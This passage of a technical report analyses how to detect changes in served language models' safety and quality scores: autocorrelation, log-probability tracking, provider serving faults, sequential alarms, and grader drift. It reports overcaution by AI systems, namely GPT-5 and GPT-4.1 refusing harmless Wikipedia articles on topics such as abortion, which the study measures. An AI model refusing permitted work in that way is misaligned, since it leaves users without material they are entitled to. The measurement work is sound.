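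They attribute the pattern to server load. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends can produce waves with periods of 21 and 28 hours.

A cycle like this would be an unusual kind of autocorrelation, in which scores from the same point in the cycle share an error and scores from opposite points have opposite errors. Averaging over whole weeks would cancel these errors, but a tester who scored the old release on a Monday morning and the new one on a Saturday night could mistake the cycle for a change in the model.

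### How much of the variance is left for cycles

If time made no difference, averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.00676. The paper does not report the actual variance of the averages, but the six peaks have a combined power of 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the variance, the total is 0.00686, only 1.5% more than independent answers would produce. If cycles really made up a fifth of the variance, the total would be about 0.0082 (own calculation).

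An outage in early October also left nine gaps. The researchers filled them with the overall mean, which lowered the variance by about 1.3%, so time effects may account for nearly 3% of the variance. But a variance estimated from 693 points has a standard error of about 5%, so even 3% is indistinguishable from zero (own calculation).

The 20% arises because Fourier analysis splits even pure noise into waves. Noise has some power at every frequency, and the six frequencies were counted in the total because their power was high. With a separate 5% threshold for each of about 88 frequencies, four or five should pass by chance, and six or more would pass in roughly 30% of series without any cycle.

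The heights of the peaks are also unremarkable. If the power is scaled as the methods section describes, noise alone would produce an average power of about 118 millionths at each frequency and exceed 208 millionths in 5% of cases. The table compares each of the six peaks with the nearest period that a daily rhythm with weekly modulation would produce. One step is the distance between neighbouring frequencies in the analysis. All figures except the periods and powers of the peaks are my own calculations.

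| Observed period | Power, in millionths | Nearest predicted period | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 251 | 7 days | 0.1 |
| 5.5 days | 210 | 7 days | 0.9 |
| 30.9 hours | 224 | 28.0 hours | 1.8 |
| 21.0 hours | 271 | 21.0 hours | 0 |
| 9.6 hours | 229 | 8.4 hours | 7.5 |
| 8.6 hours | 207 | 8.4 hours | 1.5 |

The best argument for a real cycle is in the fourth row. The highest of the six peaks is exactly at a frequency the theory predicts, and another is almost exactly at a week. But about a quarter of frequencies lie within one step of a predicted one, so one or two of six random peaks would match by chance. Three matched, but two of those are neighbours that partly measure the same thing. A peak as high as the one at 21 hours would appear at some frequency in roughly 40% of series of pure noise (own calculation).

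The study neither establishes a cycle nor rules out one large enough to matter for safety scores. The variance estimate is uncertain enough that there could be time effects of about three points on a 100-point scale. Ten answers per time point are too few to detect such effects, because sampling noise alone is about eight points.

For the same reason, low autocorrelation in this series would be weak evidence of low autocorrelation in a large benchmark. Time effects of 1.4 points, which correspond to the 3% estimate, would be barely detectable in averages of ten answers, but would make up about three-quarters of the variance with 1,000 answers per time point (own calculation). If these effects also persisted from one time point to the next, the large benchmark's scores would be strongly autocorrelated. Tschisgale and Wulff's recommendation to spread measurements over a full week is therefore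 a sensible precaution even if their cycle is noise.

### Tracking token probabilities

Scores are a coarse way to tell whether a served model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. About 23% of the endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log-probabilities. Batching and hardware make these fluctuate between requests, so the method compares averages from two periods.

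In the laboratory, the researchers tested the difference with a permutation test, which pools the measurements from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often a random split gives a difference as large as the observed one. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test.

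A permutation test requires exchangeable measurements, meaning that without a change every order of them would be equally likely. The laboratory samples met this condition because the researchers drew them at random from a large pool. Hourly measurements of a live service meet it only if their errors are not autocorrelated. Otherwise, shuffling separates neighbouring hours with similar errors, which the real split mostly keeps together, so the shuffled differences come out too small. With 24 hourly values on each side and ρ = 0.5, a 5% permutation test would report a change in about a quarter of unchanged series (own calculation).

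For live services, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the p-value with a rule of thumb. They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 measurements with the 24 before them. They flagged a change if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values. A difference of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

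Because the windows overlap, twelve standard deviations is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each hour, a window replaces only one of its 24 measurements. Even with independent noise, the difference between the two windows has a correlation of 0.94 with its value an hour earlier, and its absolute size has a correlation of about 0.85 (own calculation). The 100 values behind the running standard deviation span only about four days and contain a handful of independent comparisons. A standard deviation estimated from so little information is unreliable and tends to be too small, so a table of the normal distribution does not give the rule's false-detection rate.

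The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three were on models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers had no independent way to confirm the changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Many of the 37 are probably real, since a factor of 2.7 is a large shift, but an endpoint could also have moved to different hardware while serving the same model.

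One of the monitored endpoints served the GPT-4o snapshot from the physics study. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025, which agrees with the absence of drift in the physics scores. This result is weak evidence about cycles, because a daily cycle cancels when both windows cover 24 hours. A weekly cycle would keep about 84% of its height (own calculation), but would pass the threshold only if it shifted token probabilities enormously. Also, the first token after "x" may stay the same even when something goes wrong later in a long physics solution.

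### Prompts on the edge

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT for these endpoints, a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt almost always gets the same first token, so a slight change in the model goes undetected. On a border input, the same change can break the tie, so that one of the tied tokens stops appearing.

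The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. They chose up to five border inputs for each, collected 50 reference answers per prompt, and then took three new answers per prompt every day. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. They reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. The provider's public changelog explains the change at one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Changelog entries may also explain the changes at two others.

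The theory behind B3IT assumes that successive answers are independent. If they are, the four-day rule is very strict. With five prompts and two equally likely answers to each, the average distance would reach 0.5 on about one day in 1,000, and practically never for four days in a row (own calculation). But border inputs are also the prompts most sensitive to batch size and hardware. If a provider moves an endpoint to other machines for a week, all five prompts may start to favor one answer at the same time and keep doing so all week. The rule could then flag a model change that didn't happen, because it filters out only brief disturbances.

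An older approach has been tested even less on this point. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of generated text, such as sentiment and vocabulary, with a test that also treats the texts as independent. The paper uses the test to tell different models apart, so it gives no false-detection rate for one model monitored over months.

### Faults with a confirmed cause

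Providers know what they changed and occasionally publish it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, none involving the models' weights, that degraded answers from Claude models in August and September 2025.

The longest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September. The other two faults began in late August. One inserted stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese words in English answers, for four to nine days depending on the model. The other sometimes discarded the most probable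 token and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 until 4 September.

These faults show that serving errors can last for days or weeks. How much they would have changed a safety score is unknown. If misrouted requests had received unsafe answers twice as often (16% instead of 8%), the overall unsafe share would have risen by 0.06 percentage points in early August and by 1.3 points in the worst hour (own calculation). Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. In a safety test made up of conversations, the fault could affect a whole conversation.

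Such errors resemble temporary steps more than AR(1) noise. The score is normal for months, shifts for a few weeks, and then shifts back. A correction for autocorrelation should not hide either shift, even though the model stayed the same.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the company relied on noisy tests. Anthropic also says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that is correct, the explanation Tschisgale and Wulff propose for GPT-4o does not apply to Claude, although load can still change batch sizes.

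A similar episode followed in spring 2026, when Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three product changes. One was an instruction to write less, which hurt code quality from 16 April until the company removed it on 20 April. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. These episodes concern general quality and coding, and neither account reports safety scores from before, during and after a fault.

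### Changes behind an unchanged name

Outsiders have found signs of similar episodes without learning the cause. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions on 29 days. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data. On six days between 18 and 24 September, it gave August 2026, and its comments and judgments differed too. The researchers infer that the chat interface served another model or configuration under the same name.

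They compared those six days with all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. This treats the days as exchangeable, but the six fell within a single week, and neighbouring days would resemble each other anyway if errors persisted. A more cautious test would slide the same pattern of days along the series. The pattern fits in only 23 positions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 4% (own calculation). The inference is still plausible because the stated training date shifted.

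*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that slower changes are common. It measured the length of answers from 40 frozen models in head-to-head comparisons, and only eight had a stable length. Answers from one dated GPT-4 snapshot shortened by 4.0% per month for more than six months, and those from Claude 3 Opus by 3.2% per month. The analysis controls for prompt length and language, but users chose the prompts, so a gradual shift in what they asked could also have shortened the answers. The trends are therefore weak evidence that serving changed.

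A tester's prompt can change unnoticed if it contains the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), moving the date in the system prompt by one day changed whether the answer was correct on a median of 4.3% of items, about as many as changing the batch size. Moving the date further changed 6.6%. If answers differ more as the dates get further apart, the errors in daily scores will be autocorrelated. The test used 96 questions per benchmark and measured correctness, not safety. A tester can remove this source of error by keeping the date constant, but not in a consumer product where the provider writes the system prompt.

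The largest of these monitoring efforts, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. It reports sudden steps and irregular variation in the similarity of the answers over time. Text similarity is not a safety score either, and we cannot tell from a step whether the model or the service changed.

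### Repeated refusal counts

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting a repeated safety score. Its system, AI Watchman, asks models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 topics and counts refusals. The articles are mostly harmless, so a refusal usually indicates excessive caution rather than safety. The table shows the counts, in chronological order, from complete runs of 3,774 requests between June and September 2025. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a filter that classifies text.

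| System | Refused or flagged in each complete run |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 89, 89, 90, 90 |
| DeepSeek, English | 98, 95, 94, 95, 96 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 104, 104, 103 |
| GPT-4.1 | 183, 194 |
| GPT-5 | 29, 44 |

The DeepSeek counts are steady, with a standard deviation in English of 1.5 refusals, or 0.04 percentage points. Only seven articles were refused in some runs but not in others. If DeepSeek refused each of those half the time, independently, the standard deviation would be 1.3 (own calculation), so random answers alone could explain the variation, without any session error. But five runs in six weeks are too few to learn much about persistence, and the company can change which model the name "deepseek-chat" refers to.

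An incomplete run can shift the measured refusal rate even when the model has not changed. In late August, a run in English stopped after 1,480 requests with a refusal rate of 4.7%, nearly double the usual 2.5%. The completed requests covered a different mix of topics than a full run, so the two rates are not comparable.

For GPT-5, the rise from 29 to 44 refusals is more than independent noise would usually produce. If the 62 articles with inconsistent results were all coin tosses, the difference between two runs would typically be about six (own calculation). The change by topic is harder to judge. Dai and colleagues highlight a jump in GPT-5's refusals on abortion from 0% to 20%, but that is two articles in one of 52 categories, and some categories will jump by chance.

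Shortly afterwards, GPT-4.1 also refused more articles on abortion, and the researchers checked this by sending individual requests 100 times each. The model explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular runs. The repeats give a precise refusal rate after the jump, but they can't show how much the rate had changed because no one had sent 100 requests before the jump.

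No one appears to have published a series of safety scores from a fixed snapshot that is long enough to estimate autocorrelation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier drift studies and finds that none reports the smallest change it could have detected. One of those studies measured harmful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5, but only twice, two months apart, and under a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day on general benchmarks, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

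Some of the missing evidence would be easy to produce. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data, and 693 points are enough to estimate the correlation between neighbouring scores with a standard error of about 0.04 (own calculation). For refusals, based on the costs that Dai and colleagues report, two runs in each of 100 sessions would cost roughly $2,000 for DeepSeek in both languages, $11,000 for GPT-4.1 and $30,000 to $42,000 for GPT-5 (own calculation). Most of that cost is due to the length of the Wikipedia articles, so a benchmark of 1,000 short requests would cost far less.

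## Continuous alarms: did the model change or the grader?

A team monitoring a deployed model wants to detect a decline as soon as it happens, so it tests for one after every new score. Repeated testing causes more false alarms even when errors are independent, and an alarm doesn't show whether the model or the grader changed.

### Testing after every observation

A 5% test has a 5% false-detection rate only if the analyst runs it once, on a number of scores fixed beforehand. If the analyst instead compares the average of all scores so far with a known baseline after each new score, the chance of at least one false detection is 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, assuming nothing changes and errors are independent (own calculation). The chance keeps rising towards 100%, because the running average will eventually differ from the true mean by more than 1.96 standard errors.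 Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, note that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee in the same way when the analyst keeps checking the data and uses them to decide when to stop.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a z-test on a rolling window of recent marks from a language-model grader, repeating it after each new mark. This procedure, which Li calls the usual industry practice, reported a change in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Successive marks in these streams were independent, so autocorrelation did not cause the false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a simulation of month-long monitoring, warns that engineers start to ignore or disable alerts when false alarms are frequent.

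### The Page-Hinkley test

One remedy is to let evidence accumulate and raise the alarm only when it passes a high threshold. The idea goes back to a method that Page published in 1954, as *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* recounts. The Page-Hinkley test is a simple version. After each score, the analyst updates a running total:

total(t) = total(t−1) + (average so far − score(t) − δ)

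PH(t) = total(t) − lowest total so far

δ (delta) is a small tolerance. While scores vary around a stable mean, the total tends to drop by δ per step, so PH stays small. If scores fall and stay lower, the total rises, and the analyst reports a decline when PH exceeds a threshold λ (lambda).

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* gives the settings for a public website that re-tests 25 models on coding, reasoning and tool use. Each model has a separate detector for each of the three test suites. The detectors use daily median scores and start after ten days of data. For coding and reasoning, δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.30. For tool use, PH must stay above 0.50 for three daily runs for an alarm to fire. On 8 November 2026, all 75 detectors were active and none had fired.

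If a model scores 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale for 30 days and 0.85 from then on, PH passes 0.30 on the tenth day after the drop. A drop to 0.88 would also matter in a safety score, but PH then peaks at 0.11 and shrinks, because the average so far gradually sinks to the new level. The detector never fires in that case unless noise pushes PH higher (own calculation).

According to the website, random noise cancels out because it has no consistent sign. Persistent noise cancels much more slowly. If daily scores typically vary by three points and the true mean is known, a detector with δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.30 gives a false alarm once a decade or less often when errors are independent, but every three or four months at ρ = 0.5 (own calculation, from a standard approximation). AI Stupid Level chose its constants by testing them on past scores, so they account for whatever persistence those scores had.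 But an unrecognised decline in those scores would also be treated as ordinary noise and raise the threshold.

To catch sudden collapses, the website runs two fixed tasks every hour and compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the week before. It raises an alarm only if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. In a replay of past data, this method caught an artificial fall from 100 to 50 in all 22 trials, with a median delay of four hours, but few declines in safety would be that large.

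### A running bet against "no change"

An e-process is a remedy with a stronger guarantee. The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair, so the wealth stays at 1 on average.

Suppose a model's normal unsafe share is 8%. One bet multiplies the wealth by 1.92 after each unsafe answer and by 0.92 after each safe one. The average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the unsafe share doubles to 16%, the wealth grows by about 3.5% per answer and typically reaches 20 after about 90 answers. If the share rises only to 10%, this bet is too large and would lose wealth. The best bet is then about a quarter as large and needs about 1,200 answers to reach 20 (own calculation). Analysts don't know the size of a change in advance, so they usually set each bet from the results so far.

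The analyst reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. If more than 5% of bettors ever reached 20, they could all stop at that point and the average wealth would exceed 1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The 5% limit therefore holds at any stopping time, meaning any moment the analyst chooses based on the data so far.

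### Anchor items and the rule for assigning blame

To tell a worse product from a changed grader, Li proposes running two e-processes side by side.

The first process monitors the product. A cheap grader marks every answer, a stronger one marks a random 30% of them, and the process tests whether quality has fallen on some topic. The second process monitors the strong grader using anchor items, which here are 200 stored answers with fixed human marks. At every fifth position in the stream, the current strong grader re-marks one anchor drawn at random. The process tests whether the average gap between the grader's marks and the human ones has changed in either direction. A change in the product cannot affect answers already stored, so only a change in the grader can move this gap.

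A rule then attributes the change to the grader if the anchor process fires first, or if it fires within a set number of answers (the guard window) after the product process. If the product process fires and the anchor process doesn't follow within the guard window, the rule attributes the change to the product. The window is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, and the product process may fire first.

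Li tested the method on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers per condition and a change after the 300th. The first test used a real change of the strong grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the assistant answers, the new version was more lenient on four of five criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, where it missed the change in the other ten. With only 50 anchors and one re-marking per 20 answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each set.

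The rule never attributed this version change to the product, but Li points out that this was partly inevitable, because the product process detects only falling scores and the new grader raised them. A better test kept the same grader but used a stricter prompt, with instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt. With a guard window of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. With a window of 300, it did so in ten runs and was correct in the other 110. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered marks more, all 120 verdicts were correct with the 300-answer window.

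In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse. The rule still counts "grader" as the correct verdict in those runs, because nobody can trust the product scores until the grader is recalibrated. A team that took the verdict to mean the product had not become worse would miss a real decline.

Li also ran three detectors on the same stream of anchor marks. The first figure in each table cell is for assistant answers and the second is for summaries. Alarms before the change do not count as detections.

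| Detector | False detections without a change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The e-process's 97% for the new version seems to conflict with the 60 of 60 above, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change and only 58 were true detections. On assistant answers, Page-Hinkley detected the new version no more often than it gave false alarms, so its alarms there were uninformative. Its threshold was set using 60 separate streams without a change, and the e-process does not need such streams. The tolerance may partly explain Page-Hinkley's poor performance, since a tolerance close to the size of a shift cancels most of the shift.

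### When the grader's errors persist

The e-process allows non-normal errors and changing variance, but it requires the expected error, given everything seen so far, to stay at its baseline. Autocorrelation breaks this condition. If the grader has been lenient today and leniency tends to last, the next mark will probably be lenient too, so the bet is no longer fair.

For small bets of constant size, autocorrelation raises the probability of ever reaching the threshold from α to about α^(1/f), where f is the variance inflation factor. A nominal 5% becomes 20% at ρ = 0.3, 37% at ρ = 0.5 and 72% at ρ = 0.8. A bettor who used each error to predict the next could keep increasing their wealth without any lasting change, which would eventually make a false detection certain (own calculation).

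Persistence too small to see in single marks can still raise the 5%. Suppose anchor gaps typically vary by 0.2, the grader re-marks 50 anchors a day, and the marks from each day share an error of typically 0.02. Two marks from the same day then have a correlation of only 0.01, but the inflation factor is about 1.5, which raises the 5% to 13% (own calculation).

Li's experiments do not test for this. Each version of the grader marked every item once, and the simulations then drew anchors at random from those stored marks. An unchanged grader therefore always gave the same anchor the same mark, and successive errors were independent by design. The low rate of false detections confirms the mathematics under those conditions, but it is not evidence about a live grader that might be lenient for a week because of its serving system.

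Stored marks also make the baseline exact. A live grader sometimes gives the same item different marks, so a baseline from one pass over the anchors is slightly wrong. If repeated marks on an item typically vary by 0.1, the average over 200 anchors is off by about 0.007 (own calculation), and an e-process that runs long enough will eventually flag that error as a change.

Such a monitor can fail badly. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, applied a related betting method to the forecast errors of models for weather, electricity, traffic and similar data. The method raised at least one alarm in each of 135 runs on real data without added faults, but in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent artificial data. Some of the alarms on real data may have been justified, since real series can contain real changes.

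Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, removed that doubt with a simulation in which nothing changed. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so two successive forecasts had 95 steps in common. This overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false detection from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the guarantee for a scoring rule that did not learn from the data.

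A team that re-marks anchors could likewise space out its sessions. If hourly grader errors have ρ = 0.8, the correlation a day later is below 0.01 (own calculation). But spacing delays detection and does not help with an error that lasts until someone replaces the grader.

Two recent methods allow for autocorrelation directly. Kutta and Shao extend self-normalisation to continuous monitoring. After an initial waiting period, their method gives a confidence interval at every step, and with a chosen probability, all the intervals are meant to contain the true value. An analyst could report a change when the interval no longer contains the baseline. Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, estimate the long-run variance instead and allow the noise's statistical properties to change over time. They note that the main earlier framework of this kind excludes standard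 autoregressive noise. Both guarantees are approximations that improve with a longer waiting period, and both require the dependence between observations to fade as the gap between them grows. If a provider replaces the grader every few months, there may not be enough time for a long waiting period.

As a more basic check, Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data that contains no change and publishing how often it raises an alarm. For a grader, the repeated sessions proposed earlier would supply such data, since a fixed version re-marks the same stored answers each time.

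### Five version changes in essay graders

Li's results come from one new version and one new prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) covers more version changes in an August 2026 audit of 12 language models as essay graders. Each model marked the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows the five pairs of older and newer versions. A positive shift means the newer version is more lenient. Weighted kappa measures agreement with human marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

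| Older and newer version | Shift in average mark | Change in agreement, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Severity shifted in all five cases by more than chance would explain, even after a correction for testing several pairs. Agreement clearly changed in four. The results refuted Sunkavalli's prediction, made before collecting the data, that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. Agreement is still a poor alarm, since the Llama pair differed by 71 points without a clear change in agreement. The shifts also had no common direction, even within one model family, so a team can't correct for the next version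 in advance.

With 20 essays marked by both grader versions, a paired t-test would detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100 essays. Recalibrating a new grader with human marks on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet versions to nearly zero on average, with a typical remaining error of 6.6 points.

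Sunkavalli found that the paired test gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of comparisons between repeated marks from the same version. Those marks were collected in the same period, so the check leaves out most of the error between sessions months apart. If each session added an independent error of typically ten points, the test would give false alarms about a fifth of the time with 20 essays and more than half the time with 100. These estimates assume a spread between paired marks of 47 points, the smallest in the audit (own calculation). The five shifts are also differences between hosted services, and Sunkavalli could not separate the effects of the models from those of the systems that served them.

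One of the 12 models became unavailable during the study. If a team waits for a new grader before re-marking its anchors, the old grader may already be unavailable, so the team should store the old grader's marks in advance, preferably from several sessions.

### From quality ratings to safety scores

Neither study used a safety benchmark. The reasoning behind anchors still applies, because a stored answer to a harmful request stays the same over time, just as a stored essay does. But the numbers of anchors in these studies probably don't apply, because both used graded scales, on which a slightly stricter grader lowers many marks a little. A safety grader usually gives one of two verdicts, so a slightly stricter one changes only the borderline cases.

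In the earlier example, a new grader raised the old snapshot's unsafe share from 8.0% to 9.2%. If the two graders disagree on 3% of answers, a paired test needs about 1,600 randomly chosen anchors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all the disagreements fall among the most doubtful tenth of answers, about 160 anchors from that tenth are enough (own calculation). Those anchors would exaggerate the effect on the whole benchmark, so the team would have to weight the result to estimate it.

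Human labels on safety anchors can also become outdated. When a developer revises its policy on what counts as harmful, a grader that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels, and the anchor process will raise an alarm. The alarm is useful because scores from before and after the revision are not comparable, but the team should relabel the anchors before it concludes that the grader is wrong.

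Anchors cannot reveal an error that an unchanged grader makes only on a new model's answers, like the model-dependent verdicts that Beyer and colleagues found. If a new release phrases its refusals in a way that the grader mistakes for unsafe answers, the share of its answers marked unsafe rises while the marks on the anchors stay the same. Anyone applying Li's rule would attribute the rise to the product. To catch this error, people have to label a sample of the new release's own answers and compare their labels with the grader's.

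## Audits across releases: which differences are real?

Audits that compare several releases have to rule out both chance and faults in the measuring setup, such as a grader that misreads one model's style.

### Four model lines, three generations each

Fan and colleagues tested 12 models, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. They averaged the results over three prompt formats. Only two of the benchmarks concern safety. In one, the model judges whether a text is toxic, and the other uses yes-or-no questions to test what the model would refuse. Neither measures whether the model gives harmful help. The remaining three benchmarks cover truthfulness and social bias.

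Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points between neighbouring generations, counting rises and falls alike. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, Fan and colleagues pooled the correct answers from a line's three generations into a single rate, simulated new results for all three at that rate, and repeated this 5,000 times. The simulated scores changed by 2.22 points on average, and only one simulation in 1,000 had an average change above 3.30 points.

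That looks like a p-value far below 0.001, but Fan and colleagues don't treat it as one because the simulation treats all answers as independent. The three formats contain the same questions. If they always produced the same verdicts, each score would rest on 200 independent answers instead of 600, and the 2.22 points would become about 3.8. Reusing the questions across generations has the opposite effect. A correlation of 0.5 between two generations' answers would lower the 3.8 to about 2.7 (own calculation). The researchers stored only totals, so nobody can calculate the correct figure from their data. Still, neither adjusted figure is close to 8 points, so chance in the answers is a poor explanation for the audit's results as a whole.

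Noise may still explain many of the individual changes. The median change is 5.7 points, and the four largest account for a third of all the movement (own calculation). Fan and colleagues also report that 47.5% of the changes, 19 of 40, were downward. Pure noise would give about 50%, so this figure alone is not evidence that models often get worse. Under the independence assumption, a single change has to exceed about 5.7 points to stand out from noise. Sixteen of the 21 rises are that large but only four of the 19 falls are, so the clear changes in this audit were mostly improvements. On the two safety benchmarks, six rises and one fall are that large (own calculation).

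Some of the changes may be due more to model size than to time. Yi's second and third generations came out in the same month, and the third is simply larger. It scored 11 points higher on truthfulness and 13 points higher on recognising toxic text. But scores still moved by an average of 7.68 points across the five transitions in which the model stayed the same size.

Three scores per line cannot reveal whether errors persist. The usual estimate of autocorrelation subtracts the line's average from each score, multiplies neighbouring deviations and divides by the sum of the squared deviations. Three deviations from their own average always add up to zero, which reduces the formula to

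estimated autocorrelation = −(middle deviation)² / (sum of the three squared deviations)

The result always lies between −2/3 and 0, even if the true autocorrelation is strongly positive (own calculation).

The two changes in each series also share the middle model. If that model scores too high by chance, the series shows a rise and then a fall. With independent errors and no real change, two-thirds of such series would reverse direction. If each release instead added an independent random step to the previous score, half would. In the audit, 11 of 20 series reversed (own calculation), which fits either explanation.

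### A fall of 26.6 points

The hardest case in the audit is Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The score fell from 51.3% for Qwen2 to 24.7% for its successor, Qwen2.5. Chance is not a plausible cause, because the fall is 5.7 standard errors even if the three formats count as only one (own calculation). But guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so a broken test would produce a score close to Qwen2.5's.

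The test could have failed in several ways. Fan and colleagues ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits and cut off every response after 64 tokens. Their software then took the first option letter in the response as the model's answer or, in the third format, which asks the model to reason before it answers, the last. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers, and the software will then take whichever letter the model mentioned last.

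Almost all answers contained a readable letter, but that does not show it was the right one. The third format is unlikely to be the whole cause. If Qwen2 had scored 51.3% in every format, a drop to zero in one would have lowered the average only to 34.2% (own calculation). Qwen2.5 also fell by 22 points on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, while its other three scores fell by less than five. Either a fault in handling option letters or a real change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions could explain both large falls.

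The checks below would help to separate these explanations. Each changes one part of the test and leaves the rest alone.

| Check | Result that would point to the test |
|---|---|
| Read 50 raw answers from each model | Answers stop early, or the software picks a letter the model did not choose |
| Raise the limit from 64 to 1,000 tokens | Most of the fall disappears |
| Score each prompt format separately | The fall depends strongly on the format |
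| Shuffle the answer options | The new model keeps choosing the same letter |
| Run both models with 16-bit weights | The new model recovers and the old one barely changes |
| Compare the probabilities of the full answers | The new model prefers the true answers but gives the wrong letters |
| Rerun Qwen2 with the current software | Qwen2 no longer scores about 51% |

If the score still fell after all these checks and with a fresh sample of questions, the model would be the likely cause. Until someone runs the checks, a score at the level of guessing is better evidence of a faulty test than of a less truthful model. Fan and colleagues report that truthfulness fell by an average of 3.10 points per generation across the audit, but excluding this one change, the average was a rise of 0.3 points (own calculation). They have since changed their software to save individual answers.

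### McNemar's test

With individual answers, an analyst can use McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted to detect degraded models. Suppose an old release answers 80 of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely and the new one 98. Of the prompts that the old release handled safely, 40 now get an unsafe answer. Another 22 go the other way. The test ignores the 938 prompts on which the releases agree. If the releases were equally safe, each of the other 62 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

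(40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 5.2

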